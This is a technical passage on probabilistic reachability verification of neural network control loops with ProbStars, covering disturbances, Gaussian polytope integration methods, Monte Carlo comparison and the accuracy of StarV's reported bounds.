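If sensor noise v(k) makes the controller receive x(k) + v(k) instead of x(k), the verifier has to append the variables for v(k) before the network runs, because the splits depend on them. The state star has zeros in the new columns at that point, since a misread speed doesn't change the actual speed until the controller reacts to it.

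Real disturbances are often correlated over time. A gust of wind lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so successive values of w(k) are similar. ProbStars can represent this because Σ need not be block-diagonal, so its off-diagonal blocks can contain the correlations. Alternatively, the plant model can include the wind as a state variable that decays slowly and receives a new independent disturbance at each step.

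### How the stars grow

Let n₀ be the number of predicate variables at the start, p₀ the number of constraints on them, and N the number of ReLU neurons in the controller. After T steps:

| Quantity | Without disturbances | With n_w disturbances per step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate variables | n₀ | n₀ + T·n_w |
| Constraints on one star | up to p₀ + T·N | up to p₀ + 2T·n_w + T·N |
| Number of stars | up to 2^(T·N) | up to 2^(T·N) |

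Each truncated disturbance brings two constraints, its lower and upper bound. Each split on a star's path adds one more.

In the NNV cruise-control test, the positions and speeds of the two cars are uncertain at the start, and both accelerations are zero. Adding one disturbance per step, say in the front car's acceleration, would raise the number of predicate variables from 4 to 54 over 50 steps. A star could have up to 5,108 constraints, 5,000 of them from splits. The verifier would have to integrate a Gaussian over a 54-dimensional polytope to find the star's probability mass.

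The worst-case number of stars is the same in both columns, but disturbances can make a loop far more likely to come near it because they keep the stars splitting from step to step. This depends more on the state than on the number of variables. The network takes only the state as input, and the state's dimension never changes, so the new variables add little to the number of ways the network can divide a star within a single step.

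Consider the scalar loop

x(k+1) = x(k) − ReLU(x(k)).

The controller cancels any positive state completely, so after one step the state is zero or negative and the neuron causes no more splits. The analysis then has two stars however long it runs. A disturbance w(k) between −3 and 3 can push any state near zero to either side of it, so every star splits again at every step, and after T steps there are 2^T stars. Even with one neuron, 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵ stars.

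### What StarV does with random inputs

As its developers describe it, StarV propagates a random initial state through the loop and adds no new noise at later steps. In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues list what the user supplies, which includes a model of the loop, the property to check, an input set such as a ProbStar, the number of time steps, and computation settings, but no disturbance. Tran's slides give the cruise-control probabilities as conditional on the initial set X₀, and the plant equation in the 2019 braking study has no disturbance term. The related tool NNV seems to work the same way. Its user guide page *Neural Network Control Systems* describes an analysis that takes an initial set, a set of reference inputs such as the desired following distance, and a number of steps.

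StarV's control-loop results apply only to a system that starts in an uncertain state and then evolves deterministically. Tran and colleagues motivate probabilistic verification partly by uncertainty in sensing and actuation, but an uncertain starting state does not model sensor error that changes with every reading.

StarV may have changed since then. MaRDI's *List of research outcomes*, a catalogue of mathematical publications, includes a December 2025 journal article titled "Quantitative verification of learning-enabled systems using ProbStar reachability".

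In principle, a user could add disturbances without changing the method by including all the future disturbances in the initial state. The enlarged state is (x, w(0), w(1), …, w(T−1)), and at each step the plant applies the first disturbance in the queue and moves the others up one place. Both operations are linear, and the controller does not use the queue. The noise is then part of a random initial state, which StarV accepts. However, the plant gains T·n_w dimensions, and the number of stars grows just as fast as before.

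### The scalar loop worked in full

The scalar loop is small enough to solve by hand. Take one step,

x₁ = x₀ − ReLU(x₀) + w,

where x₀ and w are independent standard Gaussians, both truncated at −3 and 3. The unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0.

The initial star has centre 0, one basis vector equal to 1, and the constraint −3 ≤ α₁ ≤ 3. The neuron's input can be positive or negative, so the verifier splits the star at zero. It then computes x₀ − ReLU(x₀) on each branch and adds a variable α₂ for the disturbance.

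| Branch | Range of α₁ | Next state x₁ | Unsafe when | Mass of the branch | Unsafe mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0 to 3 | α₂ | α₂ > 0 | 0.497304 | 0.248652 |
| Inactive | −3 to 0 | α₁ + α₂ | α₂ > −α₁ | 0.497304 | 0.124326 |
| Total | −3 to 3 | | | 0.994608 | 0.372978 |

On the active branch, the controller cancels the state, so only the disturbance remains. The coefficient of α₁ is zero, but α₁ stays in the predicate because it determines how likely this branch is. The unsafe part requires both α₁ and α₂ to lie between 0 and 3. Each condition has probability 0.498650, so the probability of the unsafe part is their product, 0.248652.

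On the inactive branch, the command is zero, so the system is unsafe only when the disturbance outweighs the negative state. The points (−α₁, α₂) that could be unsafe fill the square [0, 3]², which again has mass 0.248652. The half where α₂ > −α₁ is unsafe. Swapping the two coordinates maps this half onto the other and leaves the Gaussian unchanged, so each half has mass 0.124326.

The unsafe mass is therefore 0.372978 out of an input mass of 0.994608, which gives a conditional probability of 0.375. For unbounded Gaussians, 0.372978 is a lower bound on the unsafe probability, and adding the tail mass of 0.005392 gives an upper bound of 0.378370. The true value for the unbounded system is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, which lies between these bounds.

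A verifier that gave ReLU(x₀) its own independent copy of x₀ would get about 0.402 for the unbounded system, which is outside these bounds.

Dividing by the input mass does not correct for the truncation in general. It gave exactly the right answer here because the calculation used only the symmetry of the two distributions, which truncating both at ±3 preserves. Suppose instead that the unsafe states are those with x₁ > 3. No truncated run reaches them, because x₀ − ReLU(x₀) is never positive and w is at most 3. The unsafe mass and the conditional probability are therefore both zero, while the true probability for unbounded Gaussians is about 0.0008. The bounds are still correct, since 0.0008 lies between 0 and 0.005392.

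### What truncation costs over many steps

Without truncating the Gaussian disturbance, almost every state becomes reachable. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) illustrates this with the system X(t+1) = X(t) + w(t), where w(t) is Gaussian and the ordinary reachable set is trivial. The paper instead uses a probabilistic reachable set, which contains the state at a given time with high probability.

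ProbStars do not need truncation in principle, because a star's probability mass is well defined even when its predicate is unbounded. Without truncation, however, the range test that lets the verifier skip unnecessary splits would rarely succeed. If a neuron's input depends on an unbounded disturbance, it can be positive or negative, however improbable one of these is, so the verifier would have to split the neuron unless earlier constraints ruled out one sign. Truncation keeps the ranges finite and the number of stars lower.

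The price is lost mass. With bounds at three standard deviations, each independent disturbance multiplies the mass of every star by 0.9973002, and after 50 steps the remaining mass is

0.9973002⁵⁰ ≈ 0.874.

With three disturbances per step it is 0.667. The truncated starting state reduces it further.

For unbounded noise, the upper bound on the probability of a violation can't be smaller than the tail mass, here 0.126. A result like "between 0 and 0.126" would be useless for certifying a system that should fail less than once in a million runs. The remedy is to move the bounds outwards:

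| Bounds, in standard deviations | Mass after 50 steps | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.9968 | 0.0032 |
| 4.5 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 |
| 5 | 0.99997 | 0.000029 |
| 6 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

The bounds would have to be about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean to bring the tail mass down to one in a billion, the scale of the smallest cruise-control probability that Tran reports. The tail falls off so quickly that a small widening of the bounds removes much of it, and for a single integral this has little drawback. In a control loop, however, wider bounds also mean larger stars, which straddle the switching points of more neurons. How many more splits this causes depends on the network, so the only way to find out is probably to try it.

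Lost mass also makes results at different time steps harder to compare. In the scalar loop, the mass of the unsafe states at step 40 underestimates their true probability, partly because 41 truncations have removed a tenth of the total mass. Dividing by the mass of the variables present at each step puts the figures on a common scale, though the caveat above about rare events still applies.

### The probability of any violation by time T

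Most safety requirements cover a period rather than a single time step. For example, a driver wants to know the probability of coming too close to the car in front at some point in the next five seconds.

Adding up the probability of a violation at each step gives the expected number of unsafe steps, which can exceed the probability that a run has at least one unsafe step. A run that is unsafe at steps 30, 31 and 32 counts three times in the sum but should count only once. Cars that get too close tend to stay too close for a while, so the overcount can be large.

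The scalar loop with a new disturbance at every step gives exact figures. At step 1, the probability of a violation is 3/8. If x₁ is positive, the controller cancels it, so x₂ is just the next disturbance and is positive half the time. The probability that both steps are unsafe is therefore 3/16. The probability that x₂ is positive, regardless of x₁, is 5/16. Hence the probability of at least one violation in two steps is

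3/8 + 5/16 − 3/16 = 1/2,

while the sum is 11/16. Continuing in this way, with a classical formula for symmetric random walks, gives the following table.

| Step T | Unsafe at step T | Sum of steps 1 to T | Unsafe at least once by step T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 0.2734 | 0.9609 | 0.5703 |
| 4 | 0.2461 | 1.2070 | 0.6172 |

By step 4, the sum is greater than 1. The chance of having had a violation keeps rising even though the probability of a violation at each single step, shown in the second column, keeps falling. Someone who looked only at that column might wrongly think the system was becoming safer.

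The per-step probabilities bound the probability of any violation, which is at least the largest of them and at most their sum. If a loop is unsafe with probability 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the probability of any violation is between 0.01, if the same runs are unsafe every time, and 0.5, if different runs are unsafe at each step. If the steps were independent, it would be 0.395. More precise per-step figures can't narrow this range, because they don't determine how violations at different steps overlap.

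The missing information is the joint history, and ProbStars have it. Each star at step T comes from one sequence of branches, and along that sequence every earlier state is an affine function of the same predicate variables:

x(k) = c_k + V_k α, for k = 0, 1, …, T.

For early steps, the columns of V_k for later disturbances are zero. A condition on x(30) is therefore a linear constraint on the same α as a condition on x(31), and the verifier can impose both at once. To do this, it must keep the centre and basis matrix from every step and apply the final predicate to them all, because the star for step 30 on its own still includes values of α that lead to other branches at later steps.

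When a single linear inequality defines an unsafe step, as in cruise control, a run is safe if the opposite inequality holds at every step. For each sequence of branches, the safe runs form a single polytope with one extra constraint per step. The verifier can compute the mass of the runs with at least one violation by summing the masses of these polytopes and subtracting the total from the input mass, which now includes all the truncated disturbances.

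Alternatively, the verifier can count each run at its first violation. After every step, it cuts off the unsafe part of each star, adds that part's mass to a running total and continues only with the safe part. The masses can be added because each run has at most one first violation. In the scalar loop, step 1 contributes 3/8. Only runs with x₁ ≤ 0 continue, and 1/8 of all runs have their first violation at step 2, so the total is again 1/2. With truncated disturbances, the verifier must also either divide each contribution by the input mass at that step before adding it, or multiply the earlier contributions by the mass of the later disturbances.

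### Motion models learned from sensor data

Tran and colleagues describe two projects that obtain a linear model of the plant while the system is running, using only camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Pramanik and colleagues' work on construction robots uses a model of human motion, and Brown, Nguyen and colleagues presented a similar approach for vehicles in 2025. When the StarV paper appeared, the developers had finished both projects but had not fully integrated them into the tool.

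Predicting the position of a worker or a vehicle with a linear motion model takes much less computation than analyzing a neural control loop. A linear model doesn't split a star, so the predicted position remains a single ProbStar at every future step, even if each step adds a disturbance. The lighter computation matters for a robot that must update its prediction before the worker moves.

The weak point is the linear model, which is fitted to the last few seconds of walking and will not predict when a worker may stop or turn round. Adding a disturbance at every step is a natural way to allow for such errors, but only if its variance is realistic, and a Gaussian is a doubtful model of a person's decision to turn.

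## Estimating the probability of a star

When a star's predicate is a box and its variables are independent, the integral that gives its mass separates into one factor for each variable. If αᵢ has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ and runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, its factor is

Φ((uᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most x. It equals ½(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function, and software can compute it to nearly full machine precision.

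This formula no longer applies after ReLU splits, because they add constraints that involve several variables, such as α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1. The range of α₁ then depends on α₂, so the integral doesn't separate into factors. The probability of satisfying a single such constraint is still easy to compute, because α₁ − α₂ is itself Gaussian. The probability of satisfying several constraints together has no closed form in general. A rare exception is the probability that m Gaussian variables with mean 0 and pairwise correlation ½ are all positive, which is 1/(m + 1).

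For the general case, the developers of ProbStars cite Alan Genz's 1992 sampling method and an improved version by Zdravko Botev. *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) describes Genz's method as the default in Fortran, Matlab and R.

The scalar loop from the previous section provides a test case. Without truncation, the unsafe part of its inactive branch is the wedge

z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ z₁,

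where z₁ = −α₁ and z₂ = α₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Its mass is exactly 1/8.

### Putting the constraints in triangular form

Both methods first whiten the variables with the earlier substitution α = μ + Lz, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The constraints become l ≤ Az ≤ u, where A = CL and the vectors l and u hold the lower and upper limits. A one-sided constraint has an infinite limit on the other side.

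The next step rotates the coordinates so that the first constraint involves only the first variable, the second only the first two, and so on. The LQ decomposition A = TQᵀ does this, where T is lower triangular and Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). The new variables x = Qᵀz are still independent standard Gaussians, since the density of z depends only on the distance from the origin.

Once x₁, …, x_{k−1} have values, constraint k confines x_k to an interval with lower end

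l̃_k = (l_k − T_k1 x₁ − … − T_k,k−1 x_{k−1}) / T_kk,

and the upper end ũ_k has the same form with u_k in place of l_k. The wedge is already triangular. Its first interval runs from 0 to infinity and its second from x₁ to infinity.

### Genz's sequential conditioning

Genz's method draws the variables one at a time, keeping each inside its interval:

1. Compute the interval for x₁ and its probability, Φ(ũ₁) − Φ(l̃₁).
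2. Draw x₁ from a standard Gaussian restricted to that interval.
3. Use x₁ to compute the interval for x₂ and its probability, draw x₂, and continue to the last variable, which needs only a probability and no draw.
4. Multiply the probabilities together.

The product is one estimate of the mass, and the method averages n such estimates. The average is unbiased for any n.

In the wedge, the first probability is ½ and the second is Φ(−x₁), so each estimate is ½Φ(−x₁). The estimates are uniformly distributed between 0 and ¼. Their mean is 1/8, the wedge's true probability, and their standard deviation is 58% of the mean. Plain Monte Carlo draws both variables freely and records 1 if the point lies in the wedge and 0 otherwise, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 265% of the mean.

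The order of the constraints affects the variance but not the mean. Finding the best order is intractable, so software uses a rule of thumb.

### Minimax tilting

Genz's method chooses each variable without looking ahead. In the wedge it often draws a large x₁, which leaves little probability for x₂. Botev corrects this by shifting the Gaussians from which the method draws. Each x_k now comes from a Gaussian with mean θ_k and variance 1, restricted to the same interval as before. (The paper writes μ for these shifts.)

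The draws no longer follow the true distribution, so each one needs a weight, the likelihood ratio between the true density and the density actually used. Its logarithm is

ψ(x; θ) = ‖θ‖²/2 − xᵀθ + Σ_k ln[Φ(ũ_k − θ_k) − Φ(l̃_k − θ_k)],

and the estimate of the mass is the average of exp ψ(X; θ) over n draws X. With θ = 0, this is Genz's method. The estimate is unbiased for every choice of θ, because the weight exactly cancels the change of density. Only the variance depends on θ.

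Botev chooses the shifts that make the largest possible weight as small as possible:

minimise over θ the maximum over x in the polytope of ψ(x; θ).

ψ is concave in x for fixed θ and convex in θ for fixed x. The problem therefore has a single saddle point (x*, θ*), which a standard equation solver usually finds by setting all the derivatives of ψ to zero. If that solution lies outside the polytope, a constrained convex solver is needed.

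For the wedge, θ₁* is about −1.14 and θ₂* is 0. The negative shift pushes x₁ towards zero, where the second constraint is easier to satisfy.

| Method | Standard deviation of one draw, relative to the mass | Draws for a 1% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 265% | 70,000 |
| Genz | 58% | 3,300 |
| Minimax tilting | 10% | 110 |

Tilting's advantage over Genz's method grows in the tails. For each of 100 random correlation matrices for 100 variables, Botev estimated the probability that every variable exceeds 1, using 100,000 points per estimate. The median relative error was 26% for Genz's method and 0.077% for tilting. With the threshold at −½, so that the region contains the mean, the medians were 1.00% and 0.17%, and tilting took about 20% longer.

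These points are quasi-random, so they fill the space more evenly than independent draws. The procedure shifts the points at random 12 times, computes an estimate each time, and reports a relative error based on how much the 12 estimates differ.

That reported error can be misleading when a few rare draws have very large weights, because a run that misses them gives an estimate that is too low and a spread that is too small. Both methods are forms of importance sampling, whose main weakness, according to Botev, is severe underestimation.

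### A deterministic upper bound

The saddle point also gives an upper bound that involves no sampling. For a fixed θ, the mass equals the average weight, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Since x* maximises ψ(x; θ*) over the polytope,

mass ≤ exp ψ(x*; θ*).

For the wedge, the bound is 0.133, about 6% above the true probability of 0.125. Without the shifts, it would be 0.25. *Package 'TruncatedNormal'*, by Botev and Belzile, describes an R package that computes both the estimate and the upper bound.

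The bound holds for any θ, so the shifts don't have to be optimal, but the maximum over x must be correct. If the solver stops early, it returns a point x̃ where ψ is slightly below its maximum, and exp ψ(x̃; θ) might then be smaller than the mass. Since ψ is concave in x, its tangent plane at x̃ is never below it. Maximising this plane over a bounded polytope is a linear program, and the result gives a valid bound except for rounding errors.

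Having a largest weight, c, also makes it possible to compute a confidence interval that doesn't depend on the observed spread. All the weights lie between 0 and c, so by Hoeffding's inequality,

n = c² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent draws are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the mass with probability at least 1 − δ. For the wedge, about 21,000 draws guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

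The tightness of the upper bound depends on the number of variables. In one of Botev's examples with five variables, the estimated probability is 2.451 in a million and the upper bound is 2.48 in a million. In another example, the bound is 51% above the estimate for 50 variables and about eight times the estimate for 250. Botev found the method generally reliable for up to 100 variables. The cruise controller has 54 variables after 50 steps with one disturbance per step, but would have 154 with three.

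### More constraints than variables

Botev's method requires linearly independent constraints, so it can't handle more constraints than variables. A truncated star with five variables starts with five constraints, if a lower and an upper bound on the same quantity count as one. The first ReLU split that cuts across the box adds a sixth, which is already too many. By the last layer of an ACAS Xu network, a star can have up to 300 split constraints on its five variables. Many will be redundant, and linear programs can find and remove those, but the rest usually still outnumber the variables.

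In triangular form, the first five constraints each introduce a new variable. The sixth has no new variable left to restrict.

Tran writes the probability of a ProbStar in Botev's form, but allows any number of constraints and variables and does not mention the rank condition. The StarV paper by Tran and colleagues does not explain how the tool treats the surplus constraints, and it gives no sample size or sampling error. When StarV discards no stars, it prints the same number as the lower and upper bounds on the violation mass, so the interval does not account for sampling error.

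There are at least three ways to handle the extra constraints, with different consequences for accuracy.

One option is to apply all the surplus constraints to the last variable. Its interval then runs from the largest of the lower limits to the smallest of the upper limits, and if that interval is empty, the draw gets weight zero. The estimate remains unbiased. The upper bound still holds because the logarithm of the interval's probability is still a concave function of the earlier variables. But this function now has kinks where the binding constraint changes, so a solver that relies on smooth derivatives may fail.

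Another approach is to select five independent constraints, estimate the mass of the larger polytope they define, and multiply it by the fraction of that mass that satisfies the remaining constraints. Botev's method can draw exact samples from the larger polytope, which makes the fraction easy to estimate. Dropping constraints can only increase the mass, so the upper bound for the larger polytope is also valid for the star. The approach works poorly if the remaining constraints exclude nearly all of the larger polytope's mass.

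The third treats the left-hand side of every constraint as a Gaussian variable. When there are more constraints than variables, the covariance matrix of these left-hand sides is singular, and many routines reject it. A common fix is to add a small number to the diagonal, which is equivalent to adding independent noise to each constraint.

Such noise is sometimes part of the model. Botev applies tilting to a statistical model with 601 survey responses and seven coefficients, where each response contributes one constraint and its own noise variable, so the rank condition holds. A star has no such noise, and adding it changes the answer. Suppose two splits confine a standard Gaussian variable to the interval from 0 to 0.000001, and the fix adds noise with standard deviation 0.0001 to each constraint. The computed mass is then about 57 times too large, and drawing more samples makes the estimate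 more precise without correcting this error.

### Thin and nearly empty stars

A star can have a small mass because it lies far from the mean or because it is thin. Tilting works well in the first case. Botev proves that, under mild conditions, tilting's relative error goes to zero as the constraints move further into the tail, while the error of Genz's method can grow without limit. The theorem doesn't cover a star that is thin because ReLU splits have cut it repeatedly.

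Consider a tiny triangle near the mean,

x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.001,

with both variables truncated at 3. Its mass is about 8 in 100 million. Suppose Genz's method draws x₁ from the whole interval from 0 to 3 and applies the third constraint only when it reaches x₂. The draw then has a nonzero weight only if x₁ is below 0.001, which happens about once in 1,250 draws. With 1,000 draws, there is a 45% chance that every weight is zero. The estimate would then be zero, and so would its reported error.

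Here a linear program solves the problem by finding the true range of x₁, from 0 to 0.001. Drawing from that range gives a relative standard deviation of 58% per draw, the same as for the wedge. Tightening the ranges is less effective in higher dimensions, where a star can be long and thin in a diagonal direction. Each variable then has a wide range, but most combinations of values lie outside the star.

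Rounding also causes errors. If an interval lies more than about nine standard deviations above the mean, Φ rounds to 1 at both ends in double-precision arithmetic, so the computed probability is exactly zero. Using the upper tail, 1 − Φ, avoids this if the program computes the tail directly instead of subtracting Φ from 1. The computed probability of a very narrow interval still loses accuracy, because the program subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

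StarV has to handle stars with very small probabilities. In the property 2 case from the first section, Tran and colleagues report 80,621 unsafe stars with a total probability of 0.00000907, an average of about one in ten billion each.

### How errors add up over many stars

The violation mass is a sum of estimates, one for each unsafe star. If star i has mass pᵢ and relative error rᵢ, and the errors are independent and unbiased, they add in quadrature:

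relative error of the sum = √(Σ pᵢ² rᵢ²) / Σ pᵢ.

For N stars of equal mass and equal error r, this is r/√N. A systematic bias adds linearly, so if every estimate is 1% too high, the sum is also 1% too high.

| 500 stars of equal mass, 1% relative error each | Relative error of the sum |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.045% |
| Correlation of 0.01 between every pair of errors | 0.11% |
| The same error in every star | 1% |

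Even a very weak correlation more than doubles the error. Correlation can arise if a program restarts the random number generator with the same seed for every star, or uses the same quasi-random points, because neighbouring stars of similar shape will then have similar errors. Unequal masses also weaken the cancellation of errors. If one star holds half the total mass, its 1% error alone contributes 0.5% to the error in the total.

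Using a single batch of plain Monte Carlo samples for all the stars can also help. Each sample falls into exactly one star (apart from boundaries), so an overestimate for one star tends to come with underestimates for others. These errors partly cancel when the probabilities of the unsafe stars are added, and the sum is the fraction of samples that fall into any unsafe star.

With many stars, bias matters far more than random error. If the 80,621 unsafe stars had equal masses, a single draw from each, with a standard deviation of 58%, would estimate the total to within about 0.2%. Extra draws would reduce this already acceptable error, but would not correct any bias from added noise or rounding.

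StarV's totals for properties 3 and 4 match the input mass to within about one part in a million, which is some indirect evidence of its accuracy. If the errors of the roughly 500 stars in each total are independent, the typical relative error of a star is probably no more than about 0.002%, since larger errors would rarely cancel so well. This accuracy is achievable, as tilting reached 0.002% in Botev's five-variable example with 10,000 points. The inference assumes that StarV estimates each star separately even when all of them are unsafe. The totals are also a poor check on very small stars, because a star with a mass of one in ten billion could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing any printed digit. The property 2 result is a sum of such stars.

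### Comparison with plain Monte Carlo

The simplest alternative ignores stars entirely. It draws random inputs, runs the network or the whole control loop on each, and counts the violations. If the true probability is p, the relative standard error after n runs is

√((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

For a violation probability of one in a million, the required numbers of runs are as follows.

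| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one violation | 3 million |
| 10% standard error | 100 million |
| 1% standard error | 10 billion |

For one in a billion, all three numbers are a thousand times larger.

Tran and colleagues ran 10 million Monte Carlo samples on the property 2 case in 223 seconds, while the exact ProbStar analysis took 1,287 seconds. If StarV's estimate of about nine in a million is right, 10 million samples should contain about 91 violations and give a standard error of roughly 10%. The published Monte Carlo estimate corresponds to only four violations, far too few to be explained by chance. At the same speed, a 1% standard error would take 1.1 billion samples and nearly seven hours. Monte Carlo is therefore faster for a rough estimate but slower than ProbStars for a precise estimate of a rare event.

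Tran and colleagues also object that so many samples could exhaust the computer's memory. Whether that happens depends on the implementation, since a program can process samples in batches and keep only the number of violations.

The number of runs Monte Carlo needs depends on p and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of neurons, disturbances or stars. This makes it attractive for long control loops. The one-neuron loop with a disturbance at every step produces about 10¹⁵ stars in 50 steps, too many to enumerate, but simulating it 100 million times is easy. Monte Carlo also works with untruncated Gaussians, so there is no tail mass to account for.

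The two approaches can be combined. In their branching method, Wang and Tsiotras estimate the Gaussian probabilities for each branch by Monte Carlo, because exact integration can be slow in high dimensions. The statistical confidence they calculate for the final verdict exceeds 99.99% on nearly all their problems. Their task is easier in one respect, because most of their experiments only test whether a network behaves correctly with probability at least 95%, which ordinary sampling can usually settle without measuring a rare event.

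## Discarding unlikely stars

An exact ProbStar analysis follows every star through every split, however improbable. StarV's approximate mode saves time by dropping any star whose mass is below a user-chosen filtering threshold, p_f. Tran and colleagues set p_f to 0.00001 in their experiments. The mode doesn't merge or enlarge the stars it keeps, so, apart from errors in estimating masses, the only uncertainty is how much of the dropped mass is unsafe.

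### The algorithm and its bounds

Let D be the total mass dropped so far, starting at zero. For a single network, the method is as follows.

1. Pass every remaining star through the next layer, splitting where necessary.
2. Estimate the mass of each resulting star.
3. Drop the stars with mass below p_f and add their masses to D.
4. After the last layer, intersect the remaining stars with the unsafe region and sum the masses of the intersections. Call this sum L.

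Splitting preserves mass, so every α in the input region belongs to exactly one kept output star or one dropped star, apart from boundaries. The kept stars contribute L to the unsafe mass. The dropped stars contribute something between nothing and D, so

L ≤ unsafe mass ≤ L + D.

For inputs with an unbounded Gaussian distribution, the upper bound also includes the tail mass:

L ≤ probability of a violation ≤ L + D + (1 − input mass).

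The earlier two-layer network, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), has three output stars with masses 0.49865, 0.34134 and 0.15731. Suppose outputs above 1 are unsafe, which happens when x exceeds 2. A threshold of 0.2 removes the third star, and the other two output only 0. The lower bound on the unsafe mass is therefore 0, and the upper bound is 0.1573, or 0.1600 with the tail mass included. The true unsafe mass is 0.0214.

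Tran and colleagues call this algorithm over-approximate. That is true of the upper bound but not of the set of stars, because dropping stars makes the computed reachable set smaller than the true one. Even if none of the kept stars touches the unsafe region, the system may still enter it, with a probability of up to D.

In a control loop, D can only grow relative to the remaining mass, because a dropped star has no successors at later steps. If the disturbances are truncated, the verifier can multiply the mass dropped at each step by the mass of the later disturbances. Without this scaling, the upper bound is still valid, but it is looser once the tail mass is added.

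### How StarV records the dropped mass

The StarV paper doesn't give a formula for its bounds, but in every row of its results table, the maximum probability over all inputs equals the upper bound plus the tail mass. The difference between the upper and lower bounds should then be D.

Property 3 on network 1-7 provides a check. Every input in the region is unsafe, so L + D should equal the input mass, 0.986574. With filtering, StarV kept 190 of the 500 output stars and reported bounds of 0.984972 and 0.985307. The recorded D is thus 0.000335, but the mass missing from the kept stars is 0.001602, almost five times as much. The exact answer therefore lies above the reported upper bound.

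Dropping 310 stars with masses below 0.00001 could remove up to 0.0031, so a true loss of 0.0016 is plausible. The loss is probably recorded incorrectly, perhaps because some dropped stars are never added to the total or because StarV underestimates their masses. For example, a thin star whose sampled mass is zero would be dropped without adding to D. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. An error in the kept stars is less likely, since the exact run on the same network matched the input mass to six decimal places.

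For property 4 on network 1-9, StarV kept 142 of 471 stars, and both bounds equal the input mass to every printed digit. This is possible if the dropped stars had a total mass below about one in a million.

There is also a way to compute the upper bound without recording D:

upper bound = input mass − safe mass of the kept stars.

For property 3, the kept stars have no safe mass, so this formula correctly gives 0.986574. However, the verifier must also estimate the mass of the safe output stars, and overestimating it would make the upper bound too low.

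### Why a small threshold can leave a large gap

The threshold applies to each star separately, but the gap between the bounds depends on the total probability discarded. For example, a threshold of 0.00001 would discard a hundred thousand stars with probability 0.000001 each, even though their total probability is 0.1.

This is roughly what happened with property 2 on network 1-6. The exact analysis produced 376,352 output stars with an average mass of 0.0000026, about a quarter of the threshold. With filtering, the gap was 0.054, so StarV must have dropped at least 5,383 stars. The true violation mass is about 0.000009.

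The gap can also open suddenly. In the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the controller u = −x, computed as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), cancels the state, so the next state is the latest disturbance. If the starting state and every disturbance are independent standard Gaussians truncated at ±3, each pass through the network cuts every star in half at x = 0. After 16 passes there are 65,536 stars, each with a mass of 0.0000146, and a threshold of 0.00001 has dropped none of them. The next pass produces 131,072 stars of mass 0.0000073, and the filter drops them all. The bounds on any unsafe event go from exact to "between 0 and 0.955". The splits were unnecessary, because the controller is a single affine map.

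The threshold p_f does limit the amount of work. The kept stars don't overlap in the space of predicate variables, and each has a mass of at least p_f, so at most 1/p_f of them remain after filtering. To limit the gap instead, a verifier could set a limit on D and drop the lightest stars for as long as D stays within it. In the example, a limit of 0.001 would allow it to drop 137 of the 131,072 stars, which would save almost no time. If the mass is spread evenly over a very large number of stars, no rule for dropping them gives both a short computation and a narrow gap.

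### The cost of filtering

An exact analysis needs masses only at the end, and only for the stars that touch the unsafe region. Filtering needs a mass for every star after every layer, including safe ones, and estimating each mass involves a multidimensional integral. Tran and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation. In their tests, filtering was worthwhile when it removed hundreds of thousands of stars but saved little time when there were only about 500.

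The verifier can avoid some of these integrals. A star that doesn't split in a layer keeps its mass, so it needs no new estimate. When a star splits in two, the verifier can estimate the mass of one part and subtract it from the star's mass to get the other, although the error may exceed the mass of a very small part.

The verifier can also discard some stars without sampling. If the variables are independent, the mass of the smallest box around a star is easy to compute and is an upper bound on the star's mass. When this bound is below p_f, the verifier can drop the star and add the bound to D. This makes D slightly too large, which is safe.

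The bounds remain valid even if a slightly wrong estimate leads the verifier to drop a star just above the threshold, as long as D increases by at least the star's true mass. Underestimating D is dangerous because it can put the upper bound below the true probability.

### The triangle relaxation

Yes-or-no verifiers have another way to avoid too many stars, which is not to split at all. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input x ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. As VeriVITAL's documentation describes, NNV can represent the output by a new predicate variable β with three constraints:

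β ≥ 0, β ≥ x and β ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of output against input, these constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower edges are the ReLU function itself, and the rest of the triangle is over-approximation. One star covers both signs of the input but adds one extra variable per neuron.

A ProbStar can't use β in this way because Tran's definition of its probability requires every predicate variable to be Gaussian. The triangle gives β a range that depends on x, but no distribution.

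Giving β a Gaussian distribution too causes problems, as the one-neuron example y = ReLU(α) shows. Here α is a standard Gaussian truncated at ±3. The constraints are β ≥ 0, β ≥ α and β ≤ (α + 3)/2, so β lies between 0 and 3. StarV's ACAS Xu tests appear to follow a convention that would give β a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another option is to give β the same standard Gaussian as α. Both versions treat β as independent of α before applying the constraints.

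| Treatment of the neuron | Mass of the whole star | Mass with y ≥ 2 | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact split | 0.997 | 0.0214 | 0.0215 |
| β has mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.0105 | 0.0256 |
| β has mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.285 | 0.0012 | 0.0043 |

More than half of the star's mass is lost in both cases, although a ReLU doesn't remove any inputs. Dividing by the remaining mass gives one answer that is too high and one that is too low by a factor of five. These numbers depend on the choice of Gaussian, and the network gives no reason to prefer either one.

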